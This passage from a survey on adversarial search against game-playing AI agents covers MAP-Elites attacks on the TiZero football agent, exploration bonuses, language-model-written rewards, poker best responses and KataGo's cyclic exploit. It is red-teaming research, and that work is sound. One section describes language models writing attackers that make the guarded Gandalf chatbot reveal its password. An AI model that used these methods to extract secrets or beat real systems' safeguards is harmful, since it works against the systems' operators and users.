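That failure more likely happened because small changes to the copy's play did not help than because the copy won too few games. A copy of the victim should win about half its games when both sides search equally, so it probably had plenty of wins and losses to compare. We would expect small changes not to help, given the argument about local equilibria, though a poor choice of settings could also have caused the failure. The approach takes more compute, because the copy has to be as large as the victim, while the other adversaries used a much smaller network.

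A researcher without access to the victim's weights could train a smaller network to imitate it, either by running the victim on many positions or by collecting its games. The search would then start from a competent player without breaking the threat model, and the smaller network would keep the amount of compute low. A related result suggests that learning from games can work well. Tseng and colleagues trained one Go transformer on KataGo's games and estimated that it was 277 Elo points stronger than the one they trained by self-play.

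None of the adversaries they list started from an imitation of its victim. Bui and colleagues used their imitation of the robot victim only to supply predictions, so their results do not show how well an adversary that started from an imitation would perform.

An imitation could have the same problem as an exact copy, since it would begin with play that the victim already handles well. But its errors might move it far enough from the victim's usual style to find new exploits. Comparing an exact copy, a close imitation and a rough one against the same victim would show how similarity to the victim affects the search, provided that the researchers also measured each one's initial playing strength, since a rough imitation might fail only because it was too weak.

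## Searching for many different exploits at once

An ordinary search scores an adversary only by its results against the victim, so it has no mechanism for keeping a second exploit once it has found a good one. To add variety, some researchers keep a collection of different attacks and improve each one separately. Others change the reward, train many adversaries side by side, or divide the game into parts. Most of these studies report how often the new adversary wins, but few check whether it relies on a different mistake by the victim.

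### How MAP-Elites works

*Quality-diversity* methods look for solutions that are both good and different from one another. One of the simplest is an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test a football-playing agent. To run MAP-Elites, the researcher supplies a *fitness function*, which measures how good a solution is, and a *feature descriptor*, which describes what kind of solution it is. The researcher then divides the possible features into cells. The cells form an archive, and each holds at most one solution.

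1. Generate some random solutions, measure their fitness and features, and put each one in the matching cell.
2. Pick a solution at random from the archive.
3. Copy it with a small random change, called a mutation.
4. Measure the copy's fitness, and use its features to find its cell.
5. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or the copy is fitter than the current occupant. Otherwise discard the copy.
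6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A solution competes only with others in its own cell. Suppose the solutions are attacks on a Go program, with one cell for attacks that win before move 150 and another for attacks that win later. The early cell holds an attack that wins 95% of games, and the late cell holds one that wins 40%. An ordinary search would drop the weaker attack, but MAP-Elites keeps it and may improve it. MAP-Elites can also use one kind of attack to find another, because a mutation of the early attack might take longer to win and land in the late cell, where it would replace the current attack if it won more than 40% of games.

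### Searching for TiZero's mistakes

Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method, MADRID, to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football and controls every player on its team except the goalkeeper. TiZero's developers trained it for 45 days, and it beat earlier agents by a large margin.

Each solution in MADRID's archive is a starting situation, given as coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The search plays up to 128 steps from each situation (a full game has 3,000) and stops if either side scores. A team gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal.

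TiZero might concede from a situation just because the ball started in front of its goal. MADRID therefore measures *regret*, which is how much better another player would have done in TiZero's place:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V_\theta(\rho, \nu) - V_\theta(\nu, \nu)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting situation, $\nu$ is TiZero's policy and $\rho$ is a *reference policy*, another agent used for comparison. $V_\theta(a, b)$ is the average score of $a$ against $b$ from that situation, so TiZero is the opponent in both terms. The true regret would use the best possible policy instead of $\rho$. No reference policy can score higher than the best possible one, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling error.

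Suppose the reference policy plays four games from a situation, scoring in three, and the fourth ends without a goal. Its average is 0.75. If TiZero then plays four games against itself from the same situation, scoring once and conceding once, its average is 0 and the regret is 0.75. The maximum possible regret is 2, and one situation in the archive reached 1.75.

Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. They used 51 reference policies (48 checkpoints from TiZero's training and three scripted bots), for a total of 8,160 cells. Mutations moved the ball and players by small random amounts. The team ran 5,000 iterations with three random seeds for each reference policy, and a run took about eight and a half days on one GPU. If each combination of policy and seed had its own run, the search used about 1,300 GPU-days, similar to some of the larger Go attacks.

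Two simpler searches served as baselines for MADRID. The first generated random situations and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero usually outplays the reference policies from random positions. The second kept an archive but filled it with new random situations instead of mutating old ones. It did about as well as MADRID early on and then fell behind, so mutating earlier situations helped.

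In about 90% of the situations that MADRID produced, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The search selected situations that were bad for TiZero, so this figure is weak evidence of how often TiZero errs in a normal match.

Some of the measured regret may also be luck. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy would each score in half of their games from a situation and never concede, so the true regret is 0. With four games each, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference policy scores every time and TiZero never does, which gives a measured regret of 1. Among 5,000 such situations, this would happen about 20 times, and MAP-Elites would tend to keep these results because it selects for the highest measured regret. Measuring regret again in new games from the archived situations would correct for this.

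### The mistakes in the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-regret situations and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. It sometimes shot into its own goal, although reference policies could counterattack from the same position. It also defended badly against slow opponents. TiZero's players always sprint, and they try to block an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one example, an attacker walked past three of them and scored.

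Some of the 11 kinds of mistake may share a cause, so they may not represent 11 separate exploit families. TiZero also missed easy chances because it shot while sprinting, whereas reference policies stopped sprinting first and scored more often. This failure and the one against slow attackers may both come from TiZero's constant sprinting.

Even so, one search found several mistakes that look unrelated, such as offside passes and weak defence against slow runners. None of the searches in Go did this. But the two comparison searches were simpler versions of MADRID, so the study does not show whether an ordinary adversary, trained from kick-off, would have missed the same mistakes.

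### Two limits of MADRID

MADRID searches over starting situations and can place all 20 players anywhere on the pitch, but an opponent has to reach those situations by legal play from kick-off and may be unable to. The 11 mistakes probably differ in how easily an opponent can cause them. Any opponent can choose to dribble slowly, and a defending team can provoke offside passes by moving its defenders upfield. An own goal that depends on an unusual arrangement of both teams would be harder to cause. To find out which mistakes an opponent can exploit in a real game, a researcher could train an adversary from kick-off and reward it for reaching the situations in the archive.

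MADRID is also limited because it guarantees variety only in the features its designers chose, the ball's position and the reference policy. A single mistake, such as passing to offside players, can fill dozens of cells because it happens all over the pitch. But if two different mistakes start from the same ball position and show up with the same reference policy, MADRID keeps only the one with higher regret. The number of filled cells is therefore a poor guide to the number of exploit families.

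### Evolving the players themselves

MAP-Elites can also store policies instead of starting situations. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) evolve both sides of a game in turn with an algorithm called GAME. GAME fixes a set of opponents, searches for varied policies that do well against each of them, and then picks some of the new policies as the next opponents.

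The program draws a picture of each game, and an image-recognition model turns the picture into a list of numbers that describes the behaviour, so the designers did not have to choose features such as ball position. The archive adjusts its cells as new behaviour appears. This removes some of the guesswork, although games that look different may still depend on the same mistake.

The original version of GAME chose new opponents whose games looked different. But how a game looks depends on both players, so a dull policy can seem novel because of the opponent it faced. Anne and colleagues instead have each candidate play all the previous opponents, and rank those opponents by how well the candidate does against them. Two candidates that produce different rankings pose different challenges, even if their games look alike.

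They tested this in three small games. In one, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. For each evolved set of cats, they took the best cat's score against each mouse in a final tournament and recorded the lowest of those scores. A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse. The typical result was 0.81 for sets evolved with the new method and 0.47 for the original, so at least one mouse usually escaped every cat in a set evolved with the original method.

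The new method did not always produce more variety. Anne and colleagues grouped all the policies in the tournament by the rankings they produced and counted how many groups each set of policies reached. In the cat-and-mouse game, cats from the new method reached 58% of the groups, compared with 48% for those from the original method. In the video game Pong, the left-hand players reached 40% with the new method and 54% with the original.

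These experiments had no trained victim to attack, so they cannot show whether GAME finds exploits that a plain search misses. A good test would use a victim with several known families of exploits, such as KataGo's December 2023 network, but it would require a lot of computation. Anne and colleagues evolved very small networks by changing their weights at random, while a single successful Go adversary took hundreds of GPU-days to train.

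### Different random seeds

The simplest way to add variety is to train many adversaries that differ only in their random seeds. Czempin and Gleave tested this indirectly by using such a population to defend a victim. They alternated between training the opponents against a fixed victim and training the victim against fixed opponents. Then they froze the victim and trained new adversaries against it. If the population had already covered most of the strategies adversaries can learn, the new ones should have had trouble winning.

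In Laser Tag, victims were trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. New adversaries needed almost twice as many steps to overtake a victim trained against 80 opponents as one trained by self-play. The results were noisy, and each increase in population size seemed to help less than the last. With enough training, the new adversaries still overtook the victims on average. Training one victim and its 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps as training the victim alone.

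In Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave tried populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents. Victims trained against these populations were much harder to exploit than those trained by self-play, but two opponents worked about as well as 16. New adversaries overtook the victims only after training for at least as many steps as the victims had. They suggest that Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation.

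The Laser Tag result suggests that even 80 seeds can leave exploits undiscovered, though the victims may instead have met the winning strategies in training and failed to learn a lasting defence. The opponents also trained against a victim that kept changing, so the experiment doesn't measure how many exploits 80 separate searches would find in a fixed one. Measuring that would require freezing the victim, training 80 adversaries against it, and sorting them by the mistakes they exploit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that fewer opponents might be enough if training rewarded them for being different from one another.

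### Bonuses for exploration

An adversary can also receive a bonus for trying something new. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, train an adversary $\alpha$ against a victim $\nu$ to maximise

$$u(\alpha, \nu) + \tau\, B(\alpha)$$

Here $u$ is the adversary's average score, $B$ is the bonus and $\tau$ sets how much the bonus counts. The weight $\tau$ starts at 1 and shrinks when the adversary's score drops, so that training ends with an adversary that wins instead of one that merely explores. Zheng and colleagues tested four bonuses:

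| Bonus | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| State coverage | Visiting a wide range of situations in current play |
| Policy coverage | Reaching situations that have been rare since training began |
| Risk | Drawing the victim towards a chosen state, normally the one it started in |
| Divergence | Acting differently from the adversary's own earlier versions |

For the first two bonuses, the program judges how unusual a situation is by its distance from similar situations in recorded play.

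In "You Shall Not Pass", the method won 83.91% of games, more than Zheng and colleagues' own run of the plain search but slightly less than the 86% in Gleave and colleagues' best plain run. The plain search again produced a blocker that won by collapsing on the ground, while the policy-coverage bonus produced one that intercepted the runner and knocked it over.

This was clearly a different strategy, but it may not have been a new exploit. A good blocker is supposed to intercept the runner, so the adversary may just have played the game well. Matches against ordinary runners and against a masked victim, as in the earlier experiments, would help settle this.

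Zheng and colleagues found a clearer case of a missed weakness in a walking robot trained to resist attacks, which had learned to keep its body low. A plain attack could not make it fall or slow down, but an attack with exploration bonuses made it lean forward and fall. They also found that a defence that stopped attacks using one bonus could fail against those using another, so different bonuses probably find different weaknesses. But in these experiments the attacker altered the robot's inputs directly, which the threat model for game-playing adversaries rules out.

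Each run still ends with a single adversary, so finding several exploits requires several runs. The policy-coverage bonus could help, because it depends on a record of past play. If that record began with games from a successful adversary, the bonus would push the next adversary away from the situations in those games. This might not work in Go, where almost every game reaches new positions, so an adversary could earn the bonus without changing its exploit.

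### Dividing the game into parts

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is a method for attacking teams of agents when the adversary cannot always see all of them. It divides the game by the number of victim agents in view, so a game against a team of three has four parts, for zero, one, two or three visible agents. The adversary learns a separate policy for each part and switches between these policies during play.

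Dividing the game this way could reveal exploits that occur only in rare situations, because a separate policy has to learn what to do there. But these situations provide little training data. In one test, the adversary saw all three opponents 65% of the time and none of them only 4% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore let the policies share experience, mostly between similar parts of the game.

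In their experiments, the victims were predators chasing prey, and the adversary controlled the prey. In one setting, each predator had a 25% chance of being out of view. The share of episodes in which the predators caught their prey was:

| Method | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Victim-play | 78% |
| Divided game | 83% |
| Divided game with shared experience | 62% |
| Full method, which also keeps the best version of each policy | 58% |

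Dividing the game weakened the attack until the policies shared experience. Across all settings, the full method lowered the victims' performance by 27% to 50% more than victim-play did, depending on what limited the adversary's view.

The prey had probably learned to exploit these particular predators, because against predators that followed a simple script, they were no harder to catch than scripted prey. But Ma and colleagues describe the prey's strategy as mostly fleeing to the edge of the map at top speed and staying there while dodging predators. They measured how well this worked but did not compare the victims' mistakes with those that victim-play exploited, so the result is evidence of a stronger attack, not of a new family of exploits.

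### Preventing self-sabotage

Outside zero-sum games, a plain search may find only sabotage, as in the coin-collecting game mentioned earlier. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* prevents this by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

Suppose the victim chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both players score 1 for the pairs A–C and B–D, 0 for A–D and B–C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. If the victim always chooses A, an ordinary adversary will choose E, which reveals nothing about the victim because E would hurt any player. The rule forbids E, since it is never the best reply to anyone. The adversary then chooses D, which is the best reply to a player who chooses B, and this exposes the victim's failure to adapt.

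The method, *rational policy gradient*, enforces the rule with an extra agent called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator estimates how its own play will change the adversary's next update, and learns to play so that the adversary develops habits that hurt the victim's performance. After training, the researcher discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

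This method found a weakness in a victim trained by self-play on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the new adversary. Its strategy depended on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise. The plain search misses this weakness because its adversary just sabotages the kitchen.

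The same study shows how much a search's objective can affect what it finds. In the coin-collecting game, where the players could not see each other, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one adversary that obeyed the rule. A second adversary, which also obeyed it, looked for behaviour that another agent could handle well but the victim could not. The victim's score fell to 0.16 against this second adversary, although it had looked robust against the first.

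Rational policy gradient can also train a varied group of agents. The usual approach rewards agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's, but agents can do well on this measure of variety even when they differ only in whom they sabotage. In a small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with two earlier methods scored 220 or 240 with their own partners and about 2 or less with others. The low scores came from agents learning to stand in front of the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 with everyone, which suggests that this kitchen has little room for different strategies.

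None of this helps in Go or other zero-sum games, where the policy that hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response to the victim. The rule is therefore already satisfied, and the attack on a fixed victim is the same as the plain attack.

### Rewards and strategies written by language models

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model GPT-4o write reward functions for adversaries. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four rewards, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each one. GPT-4o then used the training results to pick the best reward and based its next four proposals on it. After four rounds, the researchers fully trained an adversary with the winning reward, then trained it further to focus on the moments when a mistake by the victim would be most damaging.

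| Game | Plain search | With GPT-4o's reward | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo between humanoids | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shootout | 68% | 87% | 91% |

The full method's adversaries won more often than those from plain search in all three games, but plain search did unusually badly in these experiments. In "You Shall Not Pass", the full method's 85% win rate is not clearly better than that of the best plain run by Gleave and colleagues.

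The rewards may also have led the adversaries towards ordinary good play. The sumo reward gave points for standing upright, moving stably and controlling the ring, which would help any wrestler. Jiang and colleagues compare success rates but do not sort the exploits into families, and their procedure keeps only one of the four rewards in each round. Someone looking for variety could keep all four adversaries and check whether they win in different ways.

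Language models can also write the strategies themselves, as program code. Anne and colleagues describe Digital Red Queen, a system in which models write small programs that fight for survival inside a simulated computer. Each new program must compete with all earlier winners, and MAP-Elites preserves variety within each round. The system is designed to produce a robust winner, however, rather than to list all the ways of beating one opponent.

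*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) comes closer to an exploit search. In one experiment, language models wrote attackers for Gandalf, a game in which the player tries to make a guarded chatbot reveal a password. The study compared methods that only improved existing attackers with methods that also rewarded new kinds. It sorted attackers into cells by a numerical summary of each, and the methods that rewarded novelty filled more cells. A version that combined novelty with improvement, as MAP-Elites does, had the highest total score across the cells.

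Many attackers beat Gandalf's first two levels. Attackers that did well on levels 3 and 4 often did worse on levels 5 and 6, and vice versa, so the researchers kept 18 attackers instead of only the best one for each level. A search for a single attacker with the highest average score could have lost some of these specialists. But each level has a different defence, so the experiment shows that different victims need different attacks, not that the search found several weaknesses in the same victim.

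## Comparing the search with weaknesses found by other means

The results of a search do not show whether it missed any exploits, so researchers need information from another source to estimate how much a method misses. In small games, they can calculate this exactly. In larger games, they can compare the adversary with simple opponents, test it on victims with a known flaw, or look at weaknesses found by human players and other programs.

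### Games with a known answer

Timbers and colleagues tested their learned adversary in games small enough for an exact calculation. The adversary combines a tree search with a neural network. In poker, where the victim's cards are hidden, it uses the victim's policy to calculate how likely each hand is, given the victim's bets so far. It samples hands according to these probabilities, tries continuations against the victim's policy, and uses the network to evaluate the positions where the continuations stop.

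Against a player that acts at random in Leduc poker, the adversary won 98% of what an exact best response would win, compared with 85.9% in an earlier version of the paper.

A random player is an easy target because it behaves the same way in every situation. For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues ran an equilibrium-finding algorithm for ten rounds to produce a player that responds to the situation but still makes mistakes. In the bidding card game Goofspiel and on small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard, the adversary captured between 94.9% and 99.9% of this player's exact exploitability. These percentages become less reliable as the victim approaches perfect play, because a small error is then a large share of a tiny exploitability.

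Timbers and colleagues found tests against simple poker players particularly helpful while developing the method. If an adversary does badly against a victim whose best response is known, the likely cause is a fault in the code or the settings. Finding that fault in a small game takes much less computation than finding it after hundreds of GPU-days in a large one.

### Local best response

*Local best response*, the older method built for poker, uses a rule of thumb instead of learning. At each decision it follows three steps:

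1. Use the victim's policy and its past bets to calculate how likely the victim is to hold each hand.
2. Estimate what each available action would win, assuming that both players only check (decline to bet) or call from then on. For a bet, include the chance that the victim folds immediately.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the adversary can check or bet 100. From the victim's earlier bets, the method calculates that the victim has the better hand 80% of the time, so checking is worth 0.2 × 100, or 20 chips. If the victim folds to a bet 80% of the time and has the better hand whenever it calls, betting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60 chips. The method therefore bets, which exploits the victim's tendency to fold too often.

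The method can miss exploits that take more than one bet. Suppose instead that the victim always calls the first bet but always folds to a second one in the next round. Betting twice would win the 100 chips in the pot plus the victim's call of 100. But the method assumes there will be no second bet, so it values the first bet at 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100, or −40 chips. It checks and so misses the exploit.

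A learned adversary can find such a plan because it trains on the results of complete hands. However, it has to learn the value of each situation from experience, whereas local best response starts with an estimate that is sometimes exactly right. Timbers and colleagues compared the two methods in limit hold'em. The winnings are in big blinds per hand, summed over both seats:

| Victim | Exact best response | Learned adversary | Local best response |
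|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.27 (97%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 7.96 (90%) | 5.69 (65%) |

Local best response's assumption about the rest of the hand fits the player that always calls. But the random player may fold to any later bet, and the method gives no value to the chance of such a fold.

In the earlier version of the paper, the learned adversary captured only 69% against the player that always calls, even though that player's weakness is obvious.

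### Stronger victims

High scores against simple players do not guarantee high scores against strong ones. Timbers and colleagues also attacked Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game is too large for an exact answer, but other researchers had already attacked Slumbot with local best response, using different limits on what the method could do:

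| Attack on Slumbot | Winnings (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold or call only | 0.52 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 0.76 |
| Learned adversary, two bet sizes | 1.26 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes, no betting in the first two rounds | 3.76 |
| Local best response, two bet sizes, no betting in the first two rounds | 4.02 |

The learned adversary won more than the versions of local best response that could act freely from the start, but less than a third as much as the best restricted version. The comparison is inexact because the learned adversary played against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, not the original. If the reconstruction plays like the original, the learned adversary missed more than two-thirds of the available winnings, although it captured about 90% or more against most of the simple players.

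With 56 bet sizes, forbidding early bets raised the search's winnings from 0.76 to 3.76. A true best response could not gain from this rule, because it could already choose not to bet, so the unrestricted search fell at least 3.00 short of one. The rule may help because the search assumes that both players will only check or call, and this assumption causes less error after the second round, when few decisions remain.

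In Go, a better search showed that an earlier one had missed a large part of a weakness. Timbers and colleagues' first adversaries won at most about 40% of games against AlphaZero, which used 800 simulations per move. The team then trained an adversary against AlphaZero with a single simulation and raised the number in steps to 800. They report that this curriculum increased the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations, which is still well above 40%.

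### From winnings to coverage

A search can capture 98% of the exact value without finding 98% of the exploit families, but the two are more closely related in poker than in Go. The cards create different situations from hand to hand, so a best response can exploit several mistakes in the same match and add up the winnings.

Suppose a victim makes three unrelated mistakes, each in different hands, and a best response wins 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 big blinds per hand from them. An adversary that wins 0.9 in total captures 90% of the exploitability. It may have missed the third mistake, or it may exploit all three at 90% of their value. Coverage, the share of mistakes found, is 67% in the first case and 100% in the second.

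A researcher can tell these cases apart in a small game by comparing the adversary with the exact best response in each situation and adding up the losses from each mistake. Rare mistakes need particular attention because they add little to the total even when they lose a lot in the hands where they occur.

### Ready-made opponents and simple scripts

Showing that a search fell short doesn't always require an exact answer. If another opponent scores better against the victim than the adversary does, the adversary is not a best response, and that opponent's score is a better lower bound on what a best response would score.

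Gleave and colleagues attacked three pre-trained wrestlers in sumo between simulated humanoids, and also matched those wrestlers against one another. Against two of the three, at least one of the wrestlers won more often than the kneeling adversary did. The adversary's training penalised ties as heavily as losses, so win rate is a fair measure of its success.

The result proves that the search missed a better strategy, but that strategy might not be an exploit. The ready-made wrestlers had trained for at least 34 times as many steps as the adversary and may just be better at wrestling. To check, a researcher could train a new adversary starting from the most successful wrestler and see whether it develops a way of winning that works only against this victim.

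Scripts are an even cheaper comparison. Wang and colleagues wrote four for Go:

| Script | How it plays |
|---|---|
| Random | Any legal move, chosen at random |
| Edge | A random legal move as close to the edge of the board as possible |
| Spiral | Moves along the edge in a fixed anticlockwise order, working inwards |
| Mirror Go | The opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board |

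Each script passes if passing would win the game. None worked well against the original 2022 network when it used at least four visits. Against the network without search, most of the edge script's wins came as White, which receives extra points for moving second. The passing adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. A useful search should at least find an adversary that does better than the scripts, and this one did much better.

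The scripts are only partly independent of the adversarial search, because Wang and colleagues based them on how their trained adversary behaved. Mirror Go is more independent, because people have long used it against each other. It very occasionally beat the repaired network when the network played without search. No published adversary has learned to play this way, so the adversarial searches may have missed a real but unreliable weakness.

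### When a search finds nothing

A search result is hardest to interpret when the search fails and no other method has found an exploit either. Czempin and Gleave had this problem with Simple Push, where their adversaries at first did no better against the victims than the victims' self-play opponents had.

The attack worked only after a message channel was added. Channels with 10, 25, 50 and 100 possible messages were tested, and attacks succeeded with 50 and 100 but failed with 10. Training took longer and became less stable as the number of messages grew, so the main experiments used 50.

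The success with 50 messages shows that the code and training method could find an exploit in a very similar game, so a simple fault in either is a less likely reason for the earlier failure. It doesn't show that the victims in the plain game were free of exploits. The channel gave adversaries a new way to confuse a victim, and Czempin and Gleave had to train new victims to use it, so the exploits found with the channel may not exist in the plain game.

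The adversary's success also depended on its role. As the defender, which knows the real target, it scored almost twice as much as the ordinary self-play defender. As the aggressor, which doesn't know the target, it needed about 20 million training steps to match the ordinary aggressor and did only slightly better after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender has an advantage because it can mislead its opponent by how it moves. A researcher who trained the adversary only as the aggressor could have greatly underestimated how exploitable these agents were.

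How much a failure should reassure a developer depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the victim has a certain kind of weakness, and let $d$ be the probability that the search finds such a weakness if it exists. After a failed search, the probability that the weakness exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the agent has a certain kind of weakness is 50% before the search. If the search finds 90% of such weaknesses, failing to find one lowers the probability to 9%. If the search finds only 20%, failing to find one lowers it to 44%. In Simple Push, nobody knows the share $d$ of such weaknesses that the search finds, so the failed search supports no firm conclusion.

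If several searches against the same victim all fail, the victim may still have exploits, because the searches may all miss the same ones. But if only some of the searches succeed, the others must have missed something. If only one of Czempin and Gleave's three adversaries for a victim had found an exploit, that would have been direct, though limited, evidence about $d$.

### Planting a weakness

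The most direct way to estimate $d$ is to plant a flaw in the victim. The researcher changes the victim so that it makes a particular mistake, confirms with a script that an opponent can exploit that mistake, and then runs the search without hints. Repeating this with many different flaws gives an estimate of how often the search succeeds. The estimate needs a fair number of trials, because if a search finds six of ten planted flaws, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

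A small solved game would be the best place to start. The researcher could take a perfect player and add a known list of flaws. The researcher would then know how many families of exploits the victim has and could calculate coverage exactly. For example, if the victim had five unrelated flaws and ten searches together found three, coverage would be 60%.

In a large game, the victim's existing weaknesses complicate a test that uses a planted flaw. If a researcher planted a flaw in the original 2022 KataGo network, a search might find the passing exploit instead. This would be a realistic miss, but it would not show whether the search could have found the planted flaw in a victim with no other weaknesses. The researcher could measure this separately by blocking known exploits first.

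The result also depends on which flaws are planted. A victim that resigns whenever the opponent plays in the centre would be very easy to beat, while one that fails only after an exact sequence of ten unusual moves might be nearly impossible to beat by trial and error. Neither flaw is much like KataGo's weakness in judging rings, which an opponent can exploit with many different shapes and move orders. Planted flaws should therefore vary in how often random play triggers them, how much skill it takes to exploit them and how many moves separate the mistake from the loss.

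The flaws of the simple poker players are close to planted weaknesses, because researchers wrote the players to play badly and know exactly how much a best response would win against them. But these flaws affect almost every hand, so they mainly test how fully a method exploits a weakness rather than whether it can find one.

In Go, the nearest case to a deliberately planted flaw was the seki weakness, which Wang and colleagues accidentally created with their rule against early passing. Only one of their two searches against the repaired network found it, and the two searches used different methods.

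Victims from earlier attacks could also be used to test how completely a search finds exploits, with little extra work. KataGo's original 2022 network and its December 2023 network each have at least two known families of exploits. Researchers could run a new search method against both networks and count how many of the known families it finds. A method that finds only one in each network would probably miss exploits in a new victim too.

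### What years of public use revealed

People can also find weaknesses by playing against a program. Many amateurs and professionals have used KataGo to practise and analyse games since its release in 2019. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the passing weakness or the cyclic weakness before their searches found them.

This is not very surprising, because rings are so rare in ordinary play. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, commented below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the cyclic exploit. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top-level professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and is usually news in the Go world.

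At that rate, 100,000 ordinary games would include fewer than 100 with such a ring. KataGo would not lose all of those, and a player who won one might think the win was luck. To discover the exploit, someone would have to notice the pattern, suspect that it was repeatable, and play strangely on purpose. Training rewarded the adversary for this kind of play and gave it about a million games to learn.

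For other victims too, long public use is good evidence that a program lacks weaknesses that ordinary opponents often trigger and can easily recognise, but weak evidence about weaknesses that appear only when an opponent plays in a way that makes no sense against anyone else.

### Weaknesses that players already knew about

The Go community had found other weaknesses by ordinary means. Wang and colleagues compiled a list of them, largely from conversations with Wu.

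The best-known weakness involves *ladders*, a tactic beginners learn early. The attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender has only one move that escapes, and the same situation repeats one step further along a diagonal. The chase can last dozens of moves, and the result depends on which stones lie at the far end of the board. Neural networks often misjudge ladders, even with thousands of search visits.

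Programs have also overlooked that a very large group was about to be captured, in positions where an intermediate human player would have seen the danger. A third weakness involves extremely complicated openings, such as one named the Flying Dagger, in which a player has to find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Comparing the list with the published adversaries gives a mixed picture:

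| Known weakness | Countermeasure in KataGo | Found by a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders | A separate program reads ladders and passes the result to the network | No |
| Overlooked captures of large groups | The network receives liberty counts as an input | Possibly |
| Complicated openings | Extra training on a large collection of variations | No |
| Mirror Go | None listed | No |
| Rings | Training on cyclic positions since December 2022 | Yes |

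Before it switched to rings, the cyclic adversary used an exploit that seems very similar to the known problem, but nobody has shown that both come from the same mistake.

Rings are on the list even though Wang and colleagues learned of the problem only after training their adversary. They say nobody had known that an opponent could exploit it consistently. Some people may therefore have seen programs misjudge rings without realising how serious the weakness was.

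The searches did not find KataGo's ladder and opening weaknesses, but this hardly counts against them, because KataGo's developers had already dealt with both. Mirror Go is more plausibly a weakness the searches missed, although it wins too rarely to meet most thresholds for an exploit. The searches found the passing and gift exploits, which are not on the list of weaknesses found by other means. Players and searches have mostly found different weaknesses, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

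KataGo's countermeasures also suggest a convenient way to plant a weakness. A researcher could blank out the network's input about ladders, check that the network now misjudges them, and test whether a search finds the flaw. The flaw would resemble one that arose naturally in many programs, and a person who knows ladders could exploit it without help.

People can also construct difficult positions. One member of Wang and colleagues' team designed a board on which Black has several separate columns of stones beside a large White group. Black can always win by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them and connecting any other pair otherwise. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the games. The board helped inspire the search for adversaries, but it looks nothing like a normal game. An opponent might never be able to reach it by legal play, so the weakness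 it reveals may not be exploitable.

### People who learned the cyclic exploit

People did much better once a search had shown them what to look for. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the cyclic adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results:

| Opponent | Result |
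|---|---|
| JBXKata005, the strongest bot then available on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 games |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones at the start | Won |
| KataGo with 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero with 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero with 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |

In the one game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A top human player with a nine-stone advantage would win practically every game, so his win against the bot when it had that advantage shows how serious the mistake is.

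Pelrine had no access to the bots' networks and played far fewer games than an adversary needs for training. His success shows that the exploit does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on reading the victim's output. Other people have since used the exploit against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Everyone had learned about rings from the search, so none of this was an independent discovery. It confirms the exploit but doesn't indicate how many others remain. People could, however, extend what they had learned from the search. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the research team describes an online player's video showing various ring positions that KataGo and two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudged. The same player seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine extra stones.

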